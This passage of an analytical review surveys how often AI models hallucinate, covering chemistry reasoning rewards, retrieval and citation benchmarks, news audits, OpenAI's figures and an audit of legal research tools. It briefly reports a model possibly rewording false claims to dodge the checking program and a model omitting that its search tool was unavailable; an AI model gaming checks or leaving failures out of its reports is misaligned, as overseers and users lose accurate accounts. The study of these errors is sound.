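The rule increases the share of its reward that the model loses for one false claim from about 6%, which it could easily recover elsewhere, to 37%.

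The size of the improvement is harder to judge than its direction. Li and colleagues did a single training run on one model and call it a proof of concept. The same program rewarded the model during training and scored it afterwards, and it catches only claims phrased in ways its rules cover. A chemist reviewed 257 claims the program had extracted and found that 249 were correct extractions, but nobody measured how many claims the program missed. The model could therefore have lowered its rate partly by wording false claims differently. After training, it also wrote out its complete final answer during its reasoning in 22% of responses, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which the model commits to a molecule early and then describes what it has already written.

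The fabricated claims also had little to do with whether the answers were right. When Chem-R had to find a molecule from a description, about 31% of its exactly correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim in the reasoning. When Li and colleagues replaced correct claims in the reasoning with false ones, 7% of the right answers became wrong, compared with 2.3% when they only swapped in synonyms. Removing false claims from the reasoning mainly helps a chemist who reads it to decide whether to trust the answer.

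Even when the reward directly targeted these claims, 9% to 16% of responses still contained at least one, depending on the type of task. It is unclear from one training run whether longer training would have reduced this further. Claims are usually harder to check in other fields, because a program can compare a claim about a molecule with the molecule itself, while a claim about a person or a court case can be checked only against a document that someone has to find.

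## Tests with search or supplied documents

Search has removed most errors on short factual questions, because systems can look up facts they have not memorized. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of those questions are probably faulty, so SimpleQA can hardly measure further progress by systems with search. Systems still make many errors on longer and more specialized tasks. With search or supplied documents, the error rate ranges from under 1% of claims to more than half, depending on the task.

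### Search errors and reading errors

A system that retrieves documents can give a false answer in two ways. In a search error, it fails to find a document that contains the answer and answers anyway. In a reading error, it has the right document but misreads it or adds details that the document does not contain. If s is the share of questions for which the system finds what it needs, r is its error rate on those questions and g is its error rate on the rest, then

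error rate = s × r + (1 − s) × g.

Suppose a system finds the right document for 80 of 100 questions and gets 5% of those wrong, for 4 errors. It gives wrong answers to half of the other 20, adding 10 more. The table shows how the total of 14 errors changes if the developer improves one thing at a time.

| | Reading errors | Search errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4 | 10 | 14 |
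| Finds the document for 95 questions | 4.75 | 2.5 | 7.25 |
| Finds the document for all 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Finds it for 80 and declines the other 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Better search alone cuts the total sharply but can't bring it below r, which is 5% here. To go lower, the developer has to make the model read more accurately or decline more often, and the system in the last row leaves 20 questions unanswered.

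Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage placing Ali in Paris is insufficient, because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

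A program can apply this label before the model replies, because the label doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. But a document that gives a false answer also counts as sufficient, so some apparent reading errors are accurate readings of a source that disagrees with the answer key.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 deliberately difficult questions by hand. The text was sufficient to answer 63 of them (54.8%) and insufficient for the other 52. The first two columns of the table show their rounded results, and the last two are calculated from them.

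| | Wrong when text is sufficient | Wrong when text is insufficient | Wrong overall | Wrong overall if it declined whenever text was insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 26% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 30% | 14% |

Perfect search would have helped some of these models much more than others. If every question had come with sufficient text and the error rates in the first column had held, Claude's overall error rate would have fallen from 18% to 3%, but GPT-4o's only from 14% to 13%. The samples are small (Claude's 3% is two errors), and the rates are out of date because all four models are from 2024. The distinction between search errors and reading errors applies to any system that retrieves text.

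If models declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient, they would eliminate search errors but also lose right answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have avoided 21 wrong answers and lost 5 right ones, while GPT-4o would have avoided 8 and lost 12. On standard question sets, the larger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of those questions had a yes-or-no answer that a model could guess, and in others the text supplied one step and the model already knew the rest.

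Retrieval can also make a model less cautious. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident, even if the text doesn't contain the answer. Adding search may therefore reduce the caution of a model trained to abstain when working from memory.

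The more successful of the two remedies tested was a small statistical model that predicts hallucinations from the main model's stated confidence and the sufficiency label, so that the system can decline to answer when the predicted risk is high. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%. Developers can set the risk threshold to suit the application.

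The other remedy, fine-tuning a small Mistral model to say "I don't know", backfired. The answers to 400 of the 2,000 training questions, all with insufficient text, were replaced with "I don't know". On one test, the fine-tuned model declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and got 74.8% wrong, up from 59.4%. Song and colleagues had much more success when they rewarded the same reply during reinforcement learning, though they used altered math problems without documents. The training method seems to matter as much as the decision to teach abstention.

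### Summaries of a supplied document

A model that summarizes a supplied article doesn't have to search, so any hallucination is a reading error. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models on this task since 2023. It gives each model an article and tells it to summarize the text without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarize.

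In late 2025, Vectara rebuilt the test because the best models had nearly the same scores on the old one. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and they are up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are complex, such as a technical manual that explains how a processor starts up. Models made things up in their summaries much more often than on the old test, and the rate rose with an article's length and complexity.

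The strongest reasoning models did badly on the new set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was not much higher. By May 2026, a model from Ant Group led the list with 1.8%.

Vectara did not explain the pattern when it announced the figures. Models trained to reason may draw more conclusions from what they read, which the instructions forbid. A summary fails this test if it adds a background fact, even a true one. The ranking compares separate models, so it can't show that reasoning is the cause. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, is newer than R1 and differs from it in many ways.

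Errors by the detector add uncertainty, especially at the top of the list. Suppose it flags 2% of faultless summaries and catches 80% of the bad ones. If h is the true hallucination rate, the measured rate is

0.8h + 0.02(1 − h) = 0.02 + 0.78h.

A measured rate of 3.3% would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.7%, and 13.6% to about 14.9%. Detector errors of this size could account for more than half of the leader's measured rate but not for the gap between the two models, unless the detector's accuracy differs between their writing styles.

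Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells both the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommended both at the end of its announcement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by Vectara researchers about the ranking, cites the limitations of existing automatic detectors as the reason for building another judge, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article.

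### Conversations that cite their sources

HalluHard tests search and reading together, on questions where details matter. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier audit of legal research tools, and the medical questions come from published guidelines. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the research questions from papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After each opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source wherever the answer relies on one.

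For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge checks up to five claims from each answer. It looks for the cited source online, opens the full text (including PDFs) where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the test requires questions whose answers do not change. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions or arguments that do not exist.

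The table gives hallucination rates per claim, except for programming, where they are per answer.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

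Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by almost a third, but it didn't help in every subject. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose slightly on law and Opus 4.5's rose slightly on programming, though both increases may be chance. Without search, newer and larger models did better. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 nano averaged 85.1%, GPT-5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 58.8%.

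These rates are far above the roughly 1% that OpenAI reports for long answers with browsing, mainly because the questions differ. OpenAI used prompts about well-documented people, places and concepts, while HalluHard's questions cover details in little-cited papers and clinical guidelines. HalluHard's grading is also stricter. A claim fails if its source only partly supports it, and a legal claim fails if the cited page number is wrong.

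The research questions show which errors search removed. The table's first three rows are from Fan and colleagues, and the last is the third minus the first.

| Share of claims, research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference is wrong or does not exist | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
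| Either failure | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Reference is right, but source does not support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The first two rows overlap, because a claim with an invented reference usually has no support either. The last row shows only misgrounded claims. Search halved their share for Opus 4.5 but barely changed it for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which improved almost entirely by getting more references right. With search, misgrounded claims made up about three-quarters of Opus 4.5's failures and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

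Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily models can find each kind of information. A paper's title appears in many places on the web, so a page of search results is enough to correct a reference. The details of the paper's findings usually appear only in the full text, and the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which more often retrieved research papers. This probably accounts for much of the gap between them, so Opus 4.5 may be choosing sources that are easier to read rather than reading more carefully.

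The same explanation fits the rapid decline of invented references in other tests, much of which seems to depend on internet access. According to a news report republished by Human Progress, GPT-5 fabricated or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o when neither had internet access, but still got 39% of its citations wrong.

Mistakes by HalluHard's automatic judge can't explain rates this high. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. Even if every disagreement were a case where the judge wrongly marked a claim unsupported, and the rate of disagreement were the same with search, subtracting those 12 points would still leave about 17% of Opus 4.5's claims unsupported.

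Longer reasoning helped only up to a point. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on the legal questions, without search, and counted the different sources cited in the claims they extracted.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.2: hallucination rate | GPT-5.2: sources cited | Opus 4.5: hallucination rate | Opus 4.5: sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 | not tested | not tested |
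| Low | 28.8% | 798 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 44.7% | 895 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell sharply once it could reason, but moved up and down as reasoning increased further. Opus 4.5's rate stayed flat. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes had about the same rate across all four subjects, at 76.8% and 75.8%. Fan and colleagues note that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more opportunities to hallucinate. More claims raise the number of errors in an answer, but not necessarily the share of claims that are false. Opus 4.5 cited 46% more sources at the high setting than at the low one, with about the same hallucination rate, so its answers at the high setting probably contained more false claims in total.

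Errors also carried over within a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, the error rate rose in later turns, as models built on their own earlier answers. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer to a research question reappeared later. In programming, the error rate fell because the follow-up questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

A separate experiment with 350 short questions suggests where models are most likely to guess. They hallucinated more about obscure real things, such as a little-known artist's work in a local gallery, than about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had invented. A real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess tempting. (Models in Jung and Gonen's test often did describe invented terms, but that test did not compare them with obscure real ones.)

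Of the two main sources of error, Fan and colleagues expect unsupported detail in cited answers to be easier to reduce, since a model can use more computation to open and read its sources. They expect errors about obscure facts to be harder to reduce because new obscure facts keep appearing. The Opus 4.5 results support the prediction about cited answers, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's unchanged share of misgrounded claims shows that a search tool alone doesn't make a model check what it cites.

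### Questions about the day's news

On news questions, most errors arise during the search. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe an audit of six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services, about details such as exact figures and named sources. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

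The chatbots got 1,497 answers wrong, or 11.9%. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time. Suzgun and Zou used three language models to sort the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found no sufficiently relevant source | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Answered from a related source with different facts | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Six other causes together | 28.5% | 3.4% |

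The last column is calculated. The first two rows are search errors, which together account for 8.5 of the 11.9 points. When a chatbot retrieved a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

HalluHard's results are nearly the reverse, with most failures coming after the model has found a real source. The results differ because Suzgun and Zou's tasks require one detail from a short article and come with a list of possible answers, while HalluHard's require a detailed explanation with a citation for every claim. A floor measured on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the floor on the other, even for the same model.

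Search errors were much more common in Hindi. The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. They could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned an English page on the same subject, and English Wikipedia was the most-cited source for Hindi questions. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article it was based on gave 7%, but the model found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

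Publishers' restrictions also affect what a chatbot can find. The BBC blocks AI companies that collect its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. Blocking probably raises the error rate of chatbots whose developers comply, and better search technology can't remove those added errors. But the effect may be small, since other outlets often report the same facts, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy while citing the BBC in only 6.9% of its answers.

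The 11.9% is probably too low for ordinary use. When Suzgun and Zou asked for free-form answers instead of offering choices, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points. They also altered one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% under normal conditions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered questions.

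Models often detected the false premise but still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 detected only 59%, but its search often found the right facts anyway. People often misremember names or numbers when they ask about the news, so these results may reflect real use better than the main accuracy figures. However, the altered questions were designed to mislead and covered only four days.

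### Real ChatGPT conversations

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested models with browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The table covers the two reasoning models whose figures appeared earlier and two models that answer without long reasoning.

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% |
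| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% |

In OpenAI's figures, o3 was no more accurate than GPT-4o when both could browse. In the next generation, the reasoning model made fewer than half as many errors as the model that answered directly, so o3's lack of advantage was not inherent to reasoning models.

Later figures are hard to connect to these. Aigazine, summarizing the system card for GPT-5.2, gives these rates for prompts modeled on real conversations:

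| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. In the second, its share of incorrect claims is about a quarter of the August figure, but its share of answers with a major error is higher. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model's settings, so most of the drop in incorrect claims from 4.5% in August to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would come from that change. Within the second table, GPT-5.2 has 27% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5 and 21% fewer answers with a major error. GPT-5.1, released between them, did worse than both.

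In 2026, OpenAI switched to testing its models on prompts they had already failed or were likely to fail. For GPT-5.5, it used conversations in which users had reported an error. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. But according to karozieminski, the chance that an answer contained any error fell by only 3%, because the answers contained more claims.

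OpenAI has published relative improvements for the faster models that most ChatGPT users get. The first row of the table comes from Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, and the other two come from OpenAI's August 2026 document.

| | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | Conversations users had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | −52.5% | −37.3% |
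| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.5 Instant | about −60% | about −60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-5.5 Instant | more than −60% | about −30% |

If the prompts and grading stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on the medical, legal and financial prompts is 19% of GPT-5.3 Instant's (0.475 × 0.4), a total reduction of about 81%. On both sets of prompts, Sol's reduction was larger than the previous one. Reductions would shrink if error rates were approaching a floor, so this is modest evidence that these models had not reached one. The evidence comes from only two reductions, both measured by OpenAI, which does not say whether the GPT-5.6 models could browse.

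Tests on conversations that users have flagged also favor newer models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If the developer tests the newer model on the prompts the older one failed, it will fail on only 10% of them, which looks like a 90% improvement even though the two models are equally reliable. The bias is smaller if the flagged errors came mostly from models older than both.

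OpenAI (2026) used the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason. As with the August figures, the absolute error rates in these conversations don't reflect ordinary use.

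OpenAI also gave the models a task that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its own products, so the omission should be rarer there.

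## Audits and trials of legal research tools

Legal research seemed well suited to retrieval because publishers had already collected and indexed the court decisions and statutes that answers should come from, and lawyers expect every claim to carry a citation. In October 2023, LexisNexis introduced Lexis+ AI, a chatbot that searches the company's legal database before it answers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the competing Westlaw database, introduced Westlaw AI-Assisted Research a month later and a more limited tool, Ask Practical Law AI, in January 2024.

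LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted Westlaw content, and one of its executives told an interviewer that retrieval reduces them "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested three of the companies' tools in spring 2024. Two hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and the third on about 33%.

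### What "hallucination-free" meant

Part of the gap between the advertising and the results comes from how vendors define "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while a company press release used it for any plausible answer that is completely false. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations lead to documents that exist.

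A legal research tool can cite real cases and still give false answers. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, with a working citation, but another judge wrote that opinion, and the answer went on to imply that a third judge had. The answer contains no hallucination under a narrow definition that counts only citations to nonexistent cases. Under that definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI may not have met even this standard, since one user reported in 2024 that it had cited cases decided in 2025.

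LexisNexis later released a second version of the tool and said it promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucination, "not perfection".

### Why retrieval is harder in law

An earlier study by Dahl and others, cited by Magesh and colleagues, found that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Retrieval should help most with plain facts, such as the year of an obscure case. But many legal questions cannot be answered from a single document, because judges build up the law one decision at a time. An answer may have to combine documents from several courts and decades, and there may be no document that settles a new question.

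Search tools mostly look for similar wording, which doesn't show whether a document applies. A passage may come from a court in another state, or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. This limits Kalai and Vempala's argument that a checker could remove hallucinations by comparing each statement with the source document. A statement can match a court decision exactly and still be false because the decision is no longer law. The checker would also need data on which court wrote the document, when, and what other courts have done since.

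### How the audit worked

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale assembled 202 questions. They took 20 from bar exam practice materials and 20 from an existing set of questions about legal rules, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one federal appeals court's region accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
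| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a certain 1994 case? |

The researchers registered their questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them on any tool, except for one question they had already tried. Preregistration prevents researchers from running many questions and keeping only the ones that produce errors. They later reworded 15 questions, mostly to make clear that a question concerned federal courts. Leaving those out lowers each tool's hallucination rate by one or two percentage points.

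The team pasted each question into the tools by hand, starting a new conversation each time. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, instructing it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Telling a model not to hedge discourages it from abstaining, so the instruction may have raised GPT-4's hallucination rate and made retrieval look more effective than it was.

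People with legal training then graded whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. The table shows how they would grade possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
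| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Declines to answer, or gives true but irrelevant information | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which has nothing to do with marriage | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

The grading is strict in some ways. One false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question, so the hallucination rate is per response. A citation to an overruled case counts as misgrounded, although it might still give a lawyer a starting point. The grading is lenient in other ways. An answer that covers only part of the question counts as correct if nothing in it is false, and a refusal never counts as a hallucination.

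To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. This implies that graders assigning the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 37% of the time.

### Lower rates and fewer answers

The table is calculated from the counts that Magesh and colleagues published for each tool. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

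| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI improved on GPT-4 in the way retrieval is supposed to, giving 53 fewer hallucinated answers and 33 more accurate ones over the 202 questions. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closer to testing the same model with and without retrieval. The Westlaw tool gave 21 fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4, almost entirely because it left 34 more questions incomplete, and it also gave 13 fewer accurate answers.

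Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave 40. A lawyer who got a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about as likely to be misled as one who asked GPT-4.

Two figures have been published for the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a post by members of the research team, gives more than 34% for Westlaw and more than 17% for the other two tools. The preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), and the journal article both give 33% for Westlaw. The published counts are 66 out of 202 (32.7%) for Westlaw and 34 out of 202 (16.8%) for each of the others. Three more hallucinated answers would have put Westlaw above 34%. The team rechecked every hallucination grade when it added the Westlaw tool, and changed grades may explain the difference. The difference has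 no practical importance because, with 202 questions, the margin of error on the Westlaw figure is about six points in either direction.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The formula for converting a per-claim rate into a per-response rate gives a rough idea of how much the extra length raised the Westlaw tool's rate. About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination. At the same error rate per word, answers of 350 words would contain one

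1 − (1 − 0.206)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

of the time, and the Westlaw tool's rate was 44%. Length therefore explains a little less than half of the gap between the two tools, assuming that errors are spread evenly and independently through the text.

The hallucination rate also varied by type of question:

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
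| Specific to a place or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Retrieval helped most with factual recall questions, which asked only for things like the year or author of a decision. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17 of the 30 questions and Lexis+ AI on one. But Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 14, and the Westlaw tool to 23.

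On questions with a false premise, GPT-4 hallucinated less often than either tool that searches case law. The numbers are small (two hallucinated answers for GPT-4, four for Lexis+ AI and five for Westlaw), but the errors show how retrieval can mislead. Two of the questions were about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, and Lexis+ AI got both wrong while GPT-4 got both right. A search nearly always returns something, and a Wilgarten answer came from a case with a plaintiff named William Luther. Joren and colleagues similarly found that retrieved text made models less likely to decline to answer, even when it didn't contain the answer.

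### How the tools went wrong

The errors that Magesh and colleagues found were mostly mistakes about real legal documents:

- The search returned the wrong source. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
- The source no longer applied. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars from a case called *Arturo D.* as current law, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*
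- The tool misread a holding, which is a court's ruling on the question it had to decide. Lexis+ AI reported that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, citing *Byrd v. State*. In that case, the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down.
- The tool confused the court with one of the parties. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, the Westlaw tool reported that the court had recognized players' rights in the things they created. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
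- The tool confused the hierarchy of courts. The Westlaw tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska decision doesn't mention the other case.
- The tool accepted a false premise. In a trial run before the audit, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI about Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Obergefell*. It attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. She had joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright.
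- The tool invented a text. The Westlaw tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

Only the last of these is a fabrication, so checking whether the cited documents exist would have caught none of the others. To catch the Missouri error, a lawyer has to open *Byrd v. State* and read as far as the ruling.

Magesh and colleagues sorted the causes into four groups. The tools display the documents they retrieve but not the passages the model receives, so the researchers had to infer each cause by comparing the documents with the answer. Some errors had more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

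| Share of each tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, place, time or statute) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The Westlaw tool had nearly twice as many hallucinations as Lexis+ AI, so these shares exaggerate how much better its search was. Multiplying each share by the tool's overall hallucination rate gives the frequency per question. Poor search contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, inapplicable sources on about 6% and 8%, and reasoning errors on about 5% and 20%. Reasoning errors therefore account for most of the difference between the tools.

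Magesh and colleagues note that the Westlaw tool often retrieved relevant documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. A more capable model might make many fewer errors of that kind without any change to the database. It would help less with answers based on overruled cases, because the text of a decision doesn't show what a later court did to it. The publishers have separate systems, called citators, that track how later decisions treat earlier ones.

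A badly used citator can hide errors instead of removing them. Westlaw's citator puts a red flag on any case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues never saw the AI tool cite a flagged case, but they repeatedly saw it state a rule from an overruled or reversed case with no citation at all. One answer described an exception to a rule about the powers of certain courts, using language from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that issue. The researchers suspect that the tool writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, the statements most likely to be false are also the hardest for a lawyer to check, because they have no citations.

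### Access, choice of product and hard questions

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which was then available only to law firms. The team's first results, published in May 2024, therefore covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company then granted access, and the team added the Westlaw tool within days.

Ask Practical Law AI was a questionable stand-in for Thomson Reuters's main research product. It searches only articles and other guidance written by the company's own lawyers, so it lacks the cases and statutes that many of the questions require. For example, it gave an incomplete answer to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. Magesh and colleagues reply that Thomson Reuters markets the database for general legal research. The mismatch between the questions and the database explains the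 tool's incomplete answers much better than its false ones, since a tool that lacks the right document can report that. In the later test, the company's main research product hallucinated on nearly twice as many questions as Ask Practical Law AI.

A more serious objection is that the researchers made the questions hard, so the hallucination rates may be higher than those lawyers encounter. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the rate across all legal queries. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask, which depends partly on how reliable lawyers think the tools are. The researchers chose hard questions because those are the ones that call for legal research, and because they wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination. The audit is convincing as a test of that claim, since even a few errors on reasonable questions contradict a promise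 to avoid hallucinations.

The detailed counts give some idea of how the rates would change with easier questions. The easiest group contains 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of them, GPT-4 on one, Ask Practical Law AI on two, and the Westlaw tool on nine. Suppose that 80% of a lawyer's questions were of this kind and the other 20% resembled the rest of the audit:

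| | Rate on the 20 easy questions | Rate on the other 182 | Rate with 80% easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 0% | 19% | 4% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 5% | 47% | 13% |
| Westlaw | 45% | 31% | 42% |

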